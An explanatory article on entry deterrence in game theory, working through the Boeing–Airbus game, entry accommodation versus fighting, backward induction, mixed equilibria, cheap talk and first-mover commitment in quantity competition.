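# Simultaneous and sequential moves in entry deterrence: when a first mover's commitment selects one equilibrium

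## Two entry games and the terms needed to read them

Entry deterrence is whatever an established firm does to keep rivals out of its market. Economists study it with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what other parties choose. The outcome depends heavily on the order in which firms decide and what each knows when it does. If two firms decide whether to enter a market that can support only one of them, and neither knows the other's choice, either may end up with the market, and the profits at stake don't determine which. If one firm can first make an irreversible choice that its rival can see, often only one outcome remains. Two small games introduce most of the vocabulary.

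### Boeing and Airbus

Krugman's *Is Free Trade Passé?* (1987) uses a game between two aircraft makers to explain an argument about trade policy. America and Europe each have one firm that can build a 150-seat passenger aircraft, Boeing and Airbus. Each firm chooses whether to produce the aircraft, and the market is profitable for one producer but not for two. Krugman also assumed that neither region buys the aircraft, so that he could treat each firm's profit as its region's gain. This assumption does not affect the firms' decisions.

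The figures are hypothetical. If both firms produce, each loses 5. A firm that produces alone earns 100, and a firm that stays out earns 0. These are profits above the normal return on capital, so a firm that earns 0 does as well as it could by investing elsewhere.

| | Airbus produces | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing produces | −5, −5 | 100, 0 |
| Boeing stays out | 0, 100 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call such a table a payoff matrix. Each row is one of Boeing's choices, and each column is one of Airbus's. The cell where a row and a column meet shows the payoffs from that pair of choices, with Boeing's first and Airbus's second.

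To find where such a game might settle, we look for each player's best reply, which is the choice that gives it the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other player. If Airbus produces, Boeing loses 5 by producing and gets 0 by staying out, so its best reply is to stay out. If Airbus stays out, Boeing earns 100 by producing and 0 by staying out, so its best reply is to produce. The payoffs are symmetric, so the same is true for Airbus.

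A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. In the matrix, it is a cell where each firm's choice is a best reply to the other's. The cell where both firms produce is not an equilibrium, because either firm could raise its payoff from −5 to 0 by leaving. The cell where both stay out is not one either, because either firm could earn 100 by entering. The cell where only Boeing produces is an equilibrium, because Boeing would give up 100 by stopping and Airbus would lose 5 by entering. The cell where only Airbus produces is also an equilibrium, for the same reasons with the firms reversed.

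The game therefore has two equilibria in pure strategies, which are strategies that pick one action for certain. (A mixed strategy randomises over actions.) A different firm earns 100 in each equilibrium while the other earns nothing, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which equilibrium occurs. Krugman remarked that the game as it stands has no unique outcome. He obtained one by giving Boeing a head start, and a European subsidy could then overturn that outcome.

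### Fighting or accommodating an entrant

In the aircraft game the two firms are in the same position, but many questions about entry concern a firm already in the market, the incumbent, and another considering joining it, the entrant. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, a textbook chapter (Osborne 2004), gives the standard small model of this case. The entrant enters or stays out. If it enters, the incumbent either fights, for example with a price war, or accommodates the entrant and shares the market. Osborne notes that the same structure fits a politician challenging a party leader, or an animal competing for the right to mate.

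The entrant gets 0 if it stays out, 1 if it enters and the incumbent accommodates, and −1 if it enters and the incumbent fights. The incumbent gets 2 if the entrant stays out, 1 if it accommodates entry, and 0 if it fights. (Osborne's payoffs for the entrant are all higher by 1, which doesn't change any of the comparisons.) In the matrix, the entrant's payoff comes first.

| | Incumbent accommodates | Incumbent fights |
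|---|---|---|
| Entrant enters | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Entrant stays out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

The two cells in the bottom row are identical because the incumbent's plan for dealing with entry never comes into use if nobody enters.

"Enter, accommodate" is a Nash equilibrium because the entrant's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if it stayed out, and the incumbent's would fall from 1 to 0 if it fought. "Out, fight" is also a Nash equilibrium. The entrant gets 0 by staying out and would get −1 by entering against an incumbent that fights. The incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans when the entrant stays out, so it cannot gain by changing its plan, which is enough for an equilibrium. The other two cells are not equilibria, because the entrant would do better to stay out in "Enter, fight" and to enter in "Out, accommodate".

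"Out, fight" is odd because the incumbent keeps its monopoly through a threat it never has to carry out. If the entrant did come in, the incumbent would get 0 from fighting and 1 from accommodating. Osborne asks how the entrant could learn that the incumbent would fight. An entrant that always stays out never sees the incumbent respond. If entrants occasionally came in, by mistake or as an experiment, the incumbent would do better to accommodate them, and "out, fight" would not last.

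Bonanno (2015) stresses in an introductory textbook that a table of outcomes is not yet a game, because it doesn't show how the players rank those outcomes. The payoffs above are for an incumbent that prefers sharing the market to a price war. An incumbent that preferred the price war would have different numbers in the right-hand column, and its threat to fight would be genuine.

It also matters whether the incumbent can change its mind. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, use the same game with slightly different numbers and argue that the matrix is a reasonable description if the incumbent decides at the outset to fight and cannot reconsider once the rival has entered. If it can reconsider, they say, the model needs to include the timing of the decisions.

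### Trees and backward induction

A game tree shows the order in which players move. It consists of nodes, the points at which a player chooses, and branches, one for each action available there. Every path through the tree ends in a set of payoffs. The tree for the game of fighting or accommodating starts at the entrant's node. One branch, "out", ends the game with payoffs of 0 for the entrant and 2 for the incumbent. The other, "enter", leads to the incumbent's node. If the incumbent chooses "accommodate", both players get 1. If it chooses "fight", the entrant gets −1 and the incumbent gets 0.

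The leader in a game is the player who commits first, and the follower is the player who observes that choice and responds. A commitment is a choice that its maker cannot later undo, or would not want to. In this tree the entrant is the leader because it moves first, even though the incumbent has been in the market longer.

A subgame is the part of a game that begins at a single node and includes everything that can follow from it. This tree has two subgames, the whole game and the incumbent's decision after entry. Backward induction solves a tree by starting with its last decisions and working towards the first. Once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets 1 from accommodating and 0 from fighting, so it accommodates. The entrant can foresee this, so it expects 1 from entering and 0 from staying out. It therefore enters, which rules out "out, fight".

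A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies remain an equilibrium in every subgame. Osborne shows that the strategies in any Nash equilibrium are already optimal at every point that play reaches, so subgame perfection adds a requirement only at points that play does not reach, such as the incumbent's node when the entrant stays out. In his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, Mäler called threats that fail this requirement empty, because it is not in a player's interest to carry them out when the time comes.

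Backward induction gives a single answer only if the follower has a single best response. If the incumbent instead got 1 from fighting as well as from accommodating, it would be indifferent after entry. The entrant could not deduce what the incumbent would do, and both "enter, accommodate" and "out, fight" would be subgame perfect.

The word "strategy" has a stricter meaning in this setting than in ordinary speech. A strategy specifies an action at every node where the player might have to move, including nodes that the player's own earlier choices rule out. Osborne tells readers who find the word inappropriate for this that they are right. The distinction between a strategy and an action is easiest to see in the aircraft game. If the firms choose in ignorance of each other, Airbus has two strategies, produce and stay out. If Airbus watches Boeing decide first, it has four:

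- produce whatever Boeing does;
- stay out whatever Boeing does;
- do the same as Boeing;
- do the opposite of Boeing.

Boeing still has only two, because it has nothing to observe.

How far one should trust backward induction to predict behaviour depends partly on the length of the game. In the entry game, the entrant has to foresee only one decision, and the incumbent need only compare two numbers to make it. Players have more to work out in longer games, such as the centipede game that Osborne and Rubinstein describe. Two players take turns to stop or continue, and each decision to continue costs the player who makes it $1 and gives the other $2. Backward induction implies that the first player stops immediately. In experiments people tend to carry on for a while, which Osborne and Rubinstein attribute partly to embarrassment at taking $1 when it costs the other player $2, and partly to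 doubt about how the opponent reasons. In a longer version of the entry game, described by the economist Trockel, a chain store plays the game in 20 markets in turn.

### What "simultaneous" means

In a simultaneous game, each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. In a sequential game, a later mover observes an earlier choice before acting. The distinction depends on what players know when they choose, not on when they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two competing businesses planning marketing campaigns. One may commit to its plan months before the other, but if neither knows the other's choice when it decides, the game is simultaneous. Chess is sequential because each player sees the last move. It would become simultaneous if the players called out their moves without seeing each other's.

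Suppose Boeing's board approves the aircraft in March and Airbus's board votes in September. If Boeing's decision is secret, Airbus is in the same position as if both boards had voted at the same time. It cannot make its choice depend on Boeing's, so two of its four strategies, copying Boeing and doing the opposite, are unavailable. In a game tree, game theorists draw an oval around the two nodes where Airbus might be to show that it cannot tell them apart, and they call the nodes inside an information set. Backward induction cannot start there because Airbus's best choice is different at each node.

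The order of moves does not affect the outcome of every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects must each decide whether to confess, and each gets a shorter sentence by confessing whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the game with simultaneous and sequential moves, and both suspects confess in each version, since seeing the other's choice gives a suspect no reason to change his own. Boeing and Airbus, however, each want to produce only if the other does not, so a firm that learns its rival's decision has a reason to act on it. A matrix alone can therefore mislead, because the same matrix can represent several different trees. Where the order of play affects the result, the analyst has to specify the tree.

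These ideas developed over more than a century. Auguste Cournot analysed competition between two firms in the 1830s and computed what economists would now call the Nash equilibrium of their game, as Gul observes. Heinrich von Stackelberg (1934) studied the case in which one firm sets its output before the other. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explained how a party can gain by limiting its own options. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2005), Reinhard Selten later formalised this idea. Econlib dates Selten's concept of subgame perfection to 1965.

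Schelling's point applies to the incumbent. If it could bind itself to fight before the entrant decides, the entrant would stay out and the incumbent would get 2 instead of 1. Osborne points out that announcing an intention to fight achieves nothing, because the incumbent would still prefer to accommodate after entry. To become the leader, the incumbent needs a first move that leaves only one outcome.

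## Why simultaneous decisions leave several equilibria

The aircraft game has two pure equilibria because each firm profits if it produces alone and loses if both produce. Kline and Tamer (2010), in *Bounds for Best Response Functions in Binary Games*, write a general two-firm entry game in which a firm that stays out gets 0 and the other payoffs can take any value except 0. If a firm's payoff is positive when it enters alone and negative when its rival also enters, its best reply is to do the opposite of what the rival does. When this holds for both firms, the only pure equilibria are the two outcomes with a single entrant.

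There can be several equilibria even when one firm is more profitable than the other. *Static Entry Models* (Collard-Wexler, 2007) gives an example in which firm 1 earns 4 if it enters alone and loses 11 if both enter, while firm 2 earns 5 alone and loses 10 if both enter. Firm 2 does better than firm 1 in either situation, but firm 1 entering alone is still an equilibrium. If firm 2 expects firm 1 to enter, it stays out, because it would lose 10 by entering and gets 0 by staying out.

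In both games, one firm's entry turns the other's profit from entering into a loss, so each firm's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. If Boeing's profit fell from 100 to 5 instead of −5, and Airbus's did the same, both firms would produce whatever they expected of each other, and there would be only one equilibrium. With the loss, if both firms expect only Boeing to produce, Boeing produces and Airbus stays out, so the forecast is correct. A shared forecast that only Airbus will produce would also be correct. Because the firms' payoffs are identical, any argument from the matrix that Boeing will be the producer applies equally to Airbus.

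### The mixed equilibrium and its cost

If nothing distinguishes the two firms, a natural equilibrium to look for is one in which they behave alike. The only such equilibrium is in mixed strategies. Suppose Airbus produces with probability p. Boeing's expected profit from producing is −5p + 100(1 − p), or 100 − 105p. Boeing is willing to randomise only if this equals the 0 it gets by staying out, which requires p = 100/105 = 20/21, or about 95%. The same calculation for Airbus shows that Boeing must also produce with this probability.

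| Outcome | Probability | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both produce | 400/441 (90.7%) | −10 |
| Only one produces | 40/441 (9.1%) | 100 |
| Neither produces | 1/441 (0.2%) | 0 |

The expected joint profit in the mixed equilibrium is zero because losses of 10 are ten times as likely as gains of 100. The firms would make 100 between them in either pure equilibrium, so failing to coordinate costs them an average of 100.

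If a firm earns M when it enters alone and loses L when both enter, each firm enters with probability M/(M + L) in the mixed-strategy equilibrium. Raising L makes entry less likely but leaves expected profit at zero. With M = 100, raising L from 5 to 100 lowers each firm's probability of entry to one half. Both firms then enter a quarter of the time, and neither enters a quarter of the time.

In the mixed equilibrium, each firm's probability of entry has to make its rival indifferent, so it depends on the rival's payoffs and not on its own. This can produce odd results when the firms differ. In Collard-Wexler's example, firm 2 is more profitable but enters less often, with probability 4/15 against firm 1's 1/3. This is a reason not to take the mixed equilibrium too literally as a forecast, but it does show how firms that understand the game can still make a costly mistake. Kline and Tamer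 point out that both firms may enter even though neither would want to if it knew the other was entering.

The aircraft industry has had a collision of this kind. In the mid-1960s American Airlines asked manufacturers for an aircraft somewhat smaller than Boeing's planned 747. Cabral and Kretschmer (2001), in *Competition in the Wide-Body Aircraft Market*, recount that Lockheed started on a design and McDonnell Douglas followed three months later. That made three firms, including Boeing, in a market generally thought unlikely to hold more than two. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas sent proposals to the airlines within weeks of each other in September 1967. American ordered McDonnell Douglas's DC-10, and then Lockheed won the next three large orders for its L-1011. McDonnell Douglas could cancel its contract if two more airlines did not order within ninety days, but United ordered in April 1968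 and the company stayed in. Both manufacturers eventually made huge losses.

In *Entry Mistakes*, Cabral uses this episode to support two models of excessive entry, one in which firms observe their rivals' decisions only after a lag and another in which entry takes time to complete. The episode fits a purely simultaneous game less well, because McDonnell Douglas went ahead despite Lockheed's move. The losses also had other causes, including the financial collapse of Rolls-Royce, which made the L-1011's engines, and a DC-10 crash near Paris in 1974.

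### Many firms and room for only some of them

Now suppose that N identical firms decide simultaneously whether to enter, and that profit per firm falls as more of them do. The market has room for k firms if each entrant makes a profit when k enter and a loss when k + 1 enter. Any group of k entrants is then an equilibrium. An entrant that left would give up a profit, and an outsider that joined would make a loss. With fewer than k entrants an outsider would want to join, and with more than k an entrant would want to leave.

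The number of pure equilibria is therefore the number of ways to choose k firms out of N, or "N choose k", which equals N!/(k!(N − k)!). This is 2 for the aircraft game, 120 for ten firms with room for three, and 2,035,800 for thirty firms with room for seven. The equilibria differ only in which firms enter. If the firms sell an identical product and compete on price alone, there is room for just one, because a second entrant would drive the price down to cost and neither firm could recover its fixed cost. There are then N equilibria, one for each possible monopolist.

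Collard-Wexler reports a result by the economist Steven Berry that extends this to firms whose fixed costs differ. Every equilibrium still has the same number of entrants, but which firms enter can vary. For this reason, economists who estimate entry models from market data often try to explain only how many firms enter.

Even the number of entrants can vary between equilibria if some firms are tougher competitors than others. For example, a large airline and two small ones might be considering the same route. The large airline earns 10 alone but loses 1 if both small ones enter. Each small airline earns 2 if the other small one is its only rival, earns more if it is alone, and loses 1 whenever the large one enters. In one equilibrium the large airline enters alone, and in another the two small ones enter without it. The number can also vary if early entrants help later ones, for instance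 by making customers familiar with a new product.

In laboratory experiments, about the right number of players often enter the market. Seale and Olson, in *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting*, found that total entry closely matched the market's capacity, even when players differed from each other or were uncertain about the capacity. Individual players used very different strategies. Players found it harder to coordinate when the experimenters added "legitimation", where entrants make a new kind of business more acceptable.

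Kultti and Ylä-Nikkilä (2025), in *Entry and exit*, calculate how long identical firms would take to reach the number the market has room for if they all used the same mixed strategy. In one case, a fall in fixed costs raises that number from two to five, and 22 firms could enter. All 22 randomise, and they do so again each period until exactly five enter. They take five periods on average, and slightly longer if there are 42 firms. Until then, the market has too few firms 58% of the time, and welfare (consumers' gains minus firms' fixed costs) averages 0.18 per period, compared with 0.35 once five firms are in place. The model probably exaggerates the delay, because firms that have already entered must randomise again with the rest.

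### When firms also choose how much to produce

Firms usually decide how much to produce as well as whether to produce, which is another reason there can be several equilibria. Suppose two firms sell the same product and earn a margin of 12 − Q on each unit, where Q is their total output. Each firm also pays a fixed cost F unless it stays out. A firm that enters and produces q₁ while its rival produces q₂ earns a profit of q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂) − F.

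A firm that produces does best by choosing q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. If both firms follow this rule, each produces 4. The margin is then 12 − 8 = 4, so each earns 16 before paying F. This is the Cournot outcome, the equilibrium when firms choose quantities simultaneously. A firm whose rival produces nothing chooses 6 and earns 36 before paying F. A firm whose rival produces 6 would choose 3, so the margin would be 3 and the firm would earn only 9 before paying F.

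These three amounts determine the pure equilibria. Both firms producing 4 is an equilibrium if F is at most 16. One firm producing 6 while the other stays out is an equilibrium if F is at least 9, so that the outsider would not gain by entering, and at most 36, so that the producer covers its costs.

| Fixed cost F | Pure equilibria (output of each firm) |
|---|---|
| Below 9 | (4, 4) |
| Between 9 and 16 | (4, 4), (6, 0) and (0, 6) |
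| Between 16 and 36 | (6, 0) and (0, 6) |
| Above 36 | (0, 0) |

When F is between 16 and 36, this is the aircraft game again: the market has room for only one firm, and nothing determines which one enters. When F is between 9 and 16, the number of firms is also undetermined. If F = 12, for example, a firm that expects its rival to produce 4 enters, because it can earn 16 − 12 = 4 by producing the same amount. If it expects its rival to produce 6, it stays out, because it could earn at most 9 − 12 = −3 by entering, and 6 is then the rival's most profitable output.

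The monopoly equilibria at F = 12 depend on the firms choosing quantities without seeing who has entered. In Collard-Wexler's model, the firms first decide simultaneously whether to enter and then compete in quantities. Each firm would know that if it entered, its rival would cut production from 6 to 4, making entry profitable, so both would enter at F = 12. For F between 16 and 36, there would still be two pure equilibria, because both firms would lose money in the Cournot outcome.

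The original game also has a symmetric mixed equilibrium in this range. With F = 25, each firm produces 5 with probability 0.4 and otherwise stays out. Each firm loses 15 if both produce, while a firm that produces alone makes 10, so the expected profit from producing is 0.4 × (−15) + 0.6 × 10 = 0. Consumers gain from lower prices when both firms enter, but not enough to make up for the waste. Expected total surplus, which includes consumers' gains and firms' profits, is 14, while a single firm producing 6 would generate 29. Cabral finds that uncoordinated firms can have too much or too little incentive to enter from society's point of view. In his models, the incentive is too strong when two firms sharing the market would earn high profits and too weak when they would earn low profits.

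### Ways to get a single equilibrium without changing the timing

A large enough difference in costs leaves only one equilibrium even when firms choose simultaneously. Krugman considers a European subsidy of 10 paid to Airbus if it produces. Airbus would then earn 5 if both firms produced and 110 if it produced alone, so it would produce regardless of what it expected Boeing to do. If both firms knew about the subsidy, Boeing would stay out. A subsidy of 4 would not be enough, because Airbus would still lose 1 if both produced.

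Both equilibria can therefore survive quite large differences in fixed costs. In the quantity game, suppose one firm's fixed cost is 17 and the other's is 30. Either firm can be the monopolist, since each covers its costs alone and neither can make a profit against a rival producing 6. The inefficient firm may take the market and earn a profit of 6, where the efficient firm would have earned 19. If the efficient firm's fixed cost were 8, it would produce regardless and the inefficient firm would stay out.

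Private information can also produce a unique equilibrium. Suppose Boeing and Airbus each have an additional cost, and the other firm knows only that this cost is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range centred on zero. (A negative cost is a saving.) If Boeing thinks Airbus will produce with probability p, it produces when its own additional cost is below 100 − 105p. Each firm therefore has a cut-off, and an equilibrium is a pair of cut-offs that are best replies to each other.

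Let w be the width of the range. If Airbus raises its cut-off by 1, its probability of producing rises by 1/w, and Boeing responds by lowering its own cut-off by 105/w. When w is greater than 105, each adjustment is smaller than the one that prompted it, and only one pair of cut-offs is an equilibrium. When w is less than 105, the adjustments grow, and there are also equilibria in which one firm produces more readily than the other because both expect it to. A single equilibrium therefore requires the uncertainty about a firm's costs to be larger than the damage a rival does to its profits, which is a lot of uncertainty for a market worth 100.

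Both firms may still produce even when an equilibrium of this kind is unique. If w = 120, each firm produces 71% of the time, and both produce about half the time. If w = 2, each firm produces 94% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium, close to the 20/21 of the original mixed equilibrium. This gives a more realistic account of what mixing might mean, in which each firm acts on small considerations that its rival can't see instead of tossing a coin. John Harsanyi proposed this interpretation in 1973.

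Espín-Sánchez, Parra and Wang (2023), in *Equilibrium uniqueness in entry games with private information*, study firms that differ. They summarise each firm's ability to endure competition in a number they call its strength. In the settings that matter most for applied work, they show that there is always an equilibrium in which the firms' entry strategies follow the order of their strengths, and they give conditions under which it is the only one.

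Private information is also a reason to let firms decide for themselves. An authority could prevent collisions by naming the entrant, but it might pick a firm with high costs. Bolton and Farrell (1990), in *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay*, conclude that decentralised decisions are worth their coordination problems when there is little urgency or a great deal of private information, but not when the problem is urgent and private information matters less.

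Game theorists have also proposed rules for choosing among equilibria. The best known for games like this is risk dominance, from Harsanyi and Selten's work in the 1980s. For each of the two pure equilibria, one calculates how much each player would lose by deviating alone and multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. In Collard-Wexler's example, the product is 4 × 10 = 40 when firm 1 enters alone and 5 × 11 = 55 when firm 2 does, so the rule selects the equilibrium in which the more profitable firm enters.

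In the aircraft game both equilibria score 100 × 5 = 500, so risk dominance cannot separate them. A subsidy of just 1 to Airbus would break the tie in Airbus's favor, by 505 to 400, but production by Boeing alone would still be an equilibrium. If both firms expected Boeing to produce, the subsidy would give neither a reason to act differently. Risk dominance is a theory of what players will expect, and it needs support from outside the payoff matrix. Some economists have also applied it to which firm moves first.

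### Talk before entry

The simplest way for the firms to try to settle on one equilibrium is to tell each other their plans. Economists call such messages cheap talk if they cost nothing, bind nobody and cannot be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a message about a speaker's plans as self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. In the aircraft game, "We will produce" is self-committing: if Airbus believes Boeing and stays out, Boeing wants to produce. But Airbus can send the same message, and then the messages don't settle which firm will stay out.

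Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, modelled this for a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Both firms announce "in" or "out" at the same time. If only one says "in", that firm enters and the other stays out. If they say the same thing, they play the mixed equilibrium. With the aircraft payoffs, a firm whose rival says "in" expects 0 whatever it says, and a firm whose rival says "out" gets 100 by saying "in" and expects 0 by saying "out". Neither firm has a reason to say "out", so both say "in" and randomise as before.

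Farrell avoided this result by assuming that a firm does better outside the market when its rival enters than when both stay out. In *Notes on Item 30*, Rasmusen (2001) calls the assumption crucial and unusual. He suggests it might hold if the firms also competed in a second market, where the rival's costs would rise once it had entered the first. Suppose this benefit is worth 20 and the other aircraft payoffs are unchanged. Without talk, each firm enters with probability 100/125 = 80% and expects to earn 16. With one round of announcements, each says "in" about 95% of the time and expects to earn 19.8. Their expected joint profit rises from 32 to about 40, but perfect coordination would earn them 120.

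More rounds of talk help only to a limited extent. Farrell and Rabin cite Rabin's result that, with enough rounds, each player can expect at least what it would get in its rival's favourite equilibrium. That guarantees each firm 20 in the modified game but only 0 in the aircraft game, which a firm could get by staying out of the market.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, tested communication in a laboratory game with a similar conflict, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of doing so. Communication made equilibrium play more frequent, and it worked best when only one player could send messages. When both could, there was more conflict, though three rounds of messages worked better than one. By contrast, *The Value of Cheap-talk and Costly Signals in Coordinating Market Entry Decisions* reports that neither free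 nor costly messages had much effect on coordination in a market entry experiment, although players' entry decisions were more consistent with their signals when signalling cost them something.

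## How a first move picks one outcome

Talk before entry does not pick one outcome in the aircraft game because both firms can announce that they will produce, and neither has to keep its word. Krugman obtained a single outcome by giving Boeing a head start, which lets it commit to producing before Airbus decides. This changes only the order of the decisions and what Airbus knows, while the payoffs stay the same.

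### Boeing moves first

In the game tree, Boeing now chooses first, and Airbus chooses after seeing what Boeing did. Backward induction begins with Airbus, whose best reply is still to stay out if Boeing produces and to produce if Boeing stays out. Boeing therefore expects 100 from producing and 0 from staying out, so it produces.

The matrix for this game needs a column for each of Airbus's four strategies.

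| | Always produce | Always stay out | Copy Boeing | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing produces | −5, −5 | 100, 0 | −5, −5 | 100, 0 |
| Boeing stays out | 0, 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 100 |

There are three pure Nash equilibria:

- Boeing produces, and Airbus plans to do the opposite of Boeing;
- Boeing produces, and Airbus plans to stay out whatever Boeing does;
- Boeing stays out, and Airbus plans to produce whatever Boeing does.

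If Boeing produces, Airbus can earn at most 0, which it does by planning either to "do the opposite" or to "always stay out". Boeing earns 100 against either plan. If Airbus plans to "always produce", Boeing would lose 5 by producing, so it stays out and Airbus earns 100.

Only the equilibrium in which Airbus does the opposite of Boeing is subgame perfect, because "always stay out" would have Airbus turn down 100 if Boeing stayed out. Both strategies lead to the same outcome, since Boeing produces and Airbus stays out in either case. Bonanno distinguishes the outcome of backward induction, which is the sequence of moves the players actually make, from the solution, which also includes their plans for situations that never arise.

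If Airbus's strategy is "always produce", the outcome is different because Boeing stays out. Boeing does so only because it believes Airbus's threat to produce even at a loss of 5. If Boeing did produce, Airbus would do better to stay out.

Moving first does not by itself secure the market for Boeing. Like the simultaneous game, the sequential game has Nash equilibria in which either firm is the sole producer. To rule out production by Airbus, we must also assume that Boeing ignores threats that Airbus would not want to carry out. Airbus could make its threat credible by committing to produce before Boeing moved, but then Airbus would be the first mover.

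The matrix can also be used to reach the same answer. "Do the opposite" weakly dominates each of Airbus's other strategies, meaning that it gives Airbus at least as much whatever Boeing chooses, and more against at least one of Boeing's choices. If Boeing assumes that Airbus will not use a weakly dominated strategy, Boeing produces. Bonanno notes that repeatedly deleting such strategies always leaves at least one backward-induction solution, but in some games it also leaves strategies that backward induction rules out.

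### A subsidy that comes before both firms

Krugman then adds Europe's government as an even earlier mover. It commits to the subsidy of 10 for Airbus before Boeing can make its own commitment. As in the simultaneous game, the subsidy makes Airbus produce whatever Boeing does. Even with its head start over Airbus, Boeing would lose 5 by producing and get 0 by staying out, so it stays out. The subsidy of 10 raises Airbus's profit from 0 to 110, and Krugman counts the 100 beyond the subsidy as a transfer from America to Europe.

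The timing of the subsidy is essential. Suppose Boeing committed first and Europe then decided whether to pay. If it paid, Airbus would produce and lose 5 before counting the subsidy, so Europe as a whole would be 5 worse off than if Airbus stayed out. A government that cared only about European income would not pay, and Boeing could foresee this. A subsidy promise that the government can break is no more credible than Airbus's own threat to produce.

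Krugman credits this argument to James Brander and Barbara Spencer, who published it in 1983 and 1985. He compares the government's role to moves that firms make themselves in other models, such as investing in excess capacity or in research and development.

### When backward induction gives one answer

Backward induction gave a single answer in both versions of the aircraft game. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, prove that every finite game with perfect information and "without relevant ties" has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium, and therefore one backward-induction outcome. A game has perfect information if each player, when it moves, knows every earlier move. It is without relevant ties if, at every node, the player who moves there would get a different payoff from each ending that play can still reach.

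The proof is by induction on the length of the game, meaning the largest number of moves it can take. A game with no moves has only one ending, so there is nothing to choose. Now suppose the result holds for all games shorter than a given game. Each first move leads to a shorter game, which also has no relevant ties and therefore has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium. The first mover can thus predict a single ending for each of its moves. Because there are no relevant ties, its payoffs at these endings are all different, so exactly one move gives it the highest payoff. It must choose that move, so the whole game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium.

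This condition is stricter than necessary. In the aircraft game, Boeing gets 0 at both endings that can follow if it stays out, which is a relevant tie. But Airbus chooses between those endings and is not indifferent. The argument works as long as no player, when choosing a move, predicts that two of its available moves lead to endings tied for best.

Apt and Simon also describe Robert Aumann's result that players reach the backward-induction outcome if the game has no relevant ties and it is common knowledge that the players are rational. (A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.) *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2021) extends the uniqueness result to some infinite games by a similar induction.

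A finite game with a tie still has a solution, but it may have more than one. Suppose Europe's subsidy is exactly 5. If Boeing produces, Airbus gets 0 whether it produces or not. If Airbus would then stay out, Boeing produces and earns 100. If Airbus would produce, Boeing stays out and Airbus earns 105. Both are subgame perfect equilibria. A subsidy of 4.99 leaves the market to Boeing and one of 5.01 leaves it to Airbus, but at 5 we can't determine which firm produces by backward induction.

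Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause a similar practical problem. If the subsidy is close to 5, a small mistake about Airbus's costs could lead Boeing to predict the wrong reply.

Some ties affect the outcome much less. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 units and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. If the proposer must offer a whole number of units, the responder is indifferent only when offered 0. Apt and Simon find two subgame perfect equilibria. The proposer keeps 100 if the responder would accept 0, and keeps 99 if the responder would reject it. They add that people in experiments often play neither.

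Apt and Simon show that all subgame perfect equilibria give the same payoffs if, whenever the player choosing is indifferent between two outcomes, every other player is too. The tie at a subsidy of 5 matters because Airbus's choice changes Boeing's payoff by 105.

Several authors have proposed rules for predicting behaviour when there are ties. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) proposes that each player judge a move by the worst outcome that reasonable play by later players could produce. With a subsidy of 5, Boeing could lose 5 by producing but is sure of 0 by staying out, so under this rule it stays out. The paper defines three versions of the rule, which differ in the later choices they treat as possible. All three give the same prediction here but can give different ones in longer games, and two of them sometimes select a move that is in no backward-induction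 solution.

*On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information* (2023) suggests that an indifferent player may favour someone whose earlier move was friendly and harm someone whose move was not. If Boeing produces, Airbus loses the chance to earn 105 and might well retaliate, since retaliating would not lower its own payoff. That risk also gives Boeing a reason to stay out.

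A common assumption in models with a leader, that an indifferent follower does what the leader would prefer, has the opposite effect. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) discusses this assumption. It is often reasonable because the leader can change its choice slightly to give the follower a strict preference. A firm that chooses how much to produce can do this, but Boeing cannot because it can only produce or stay out.

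### Selecting an equilibrium or creating a new outcome

In the aircraft game, Boeing's first move leads to an outcome that was already an equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In the quantity game, where the margin per unit is 12 minus total output and an active firm pays a fixed cost F, a first move can lead either to an equilibrium of the simultaneous game or to an outcome that was not one.

Suppose the leader chooses an output q, the follower sees it, and the leader cannot change it afterwards, for instance because its plant would be expensive to run at any other level. If the follower enters, its best output is (12 − q)/2, which gives it a profit of (12 − q)²/4 − F. The follower cannot make a profit if q is at least 12 − 2√F, so this is the smallest output that deters entry.

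When F is between 9 and 36, the entry-deterring output is 6 or less. The leader would produce 6 as an ordinary monopolist, and this is already enough to keep the follower out. Economists call this blockaded entry. When F is below 9, the leader has to choose between two courses:

- It can deter entry by producing 12 − 2√F, which is more than a monopolist would choose. The margin is then 2√F, so the leader earns 24√F − 4F before paying F.
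- It can accommodate the follower. If the leader produces q and the follower makes its best reply, the margin is (12 − q)/2. The leader's profit before F is q(12 − q)/2, which is highest at q = 6. The follower produces 3, the margin is 3, and the leader earns 18 before F.

Deterrence is more profitable if 24√F − 4F is greater than 18. This is true for F between about 0.77 and 9.

| Fixed cost F | Simultaneous equilibria | Outcome with a leader (leader's output first) |
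|---|---|---|
| Below 0.77 | (4, 4) | (6, 3), entry accommodated |
| 0.77 to 9 | (4, 4) | (12 − 2√F, 0), entry deterred |
| 9 to 16 | (4, 4), (6, 0), (0, 6) | (6, 0), entry blockaded |
| 16 to 36 | (6, 0), (0, 6) | (6, 0), entry blockaded |

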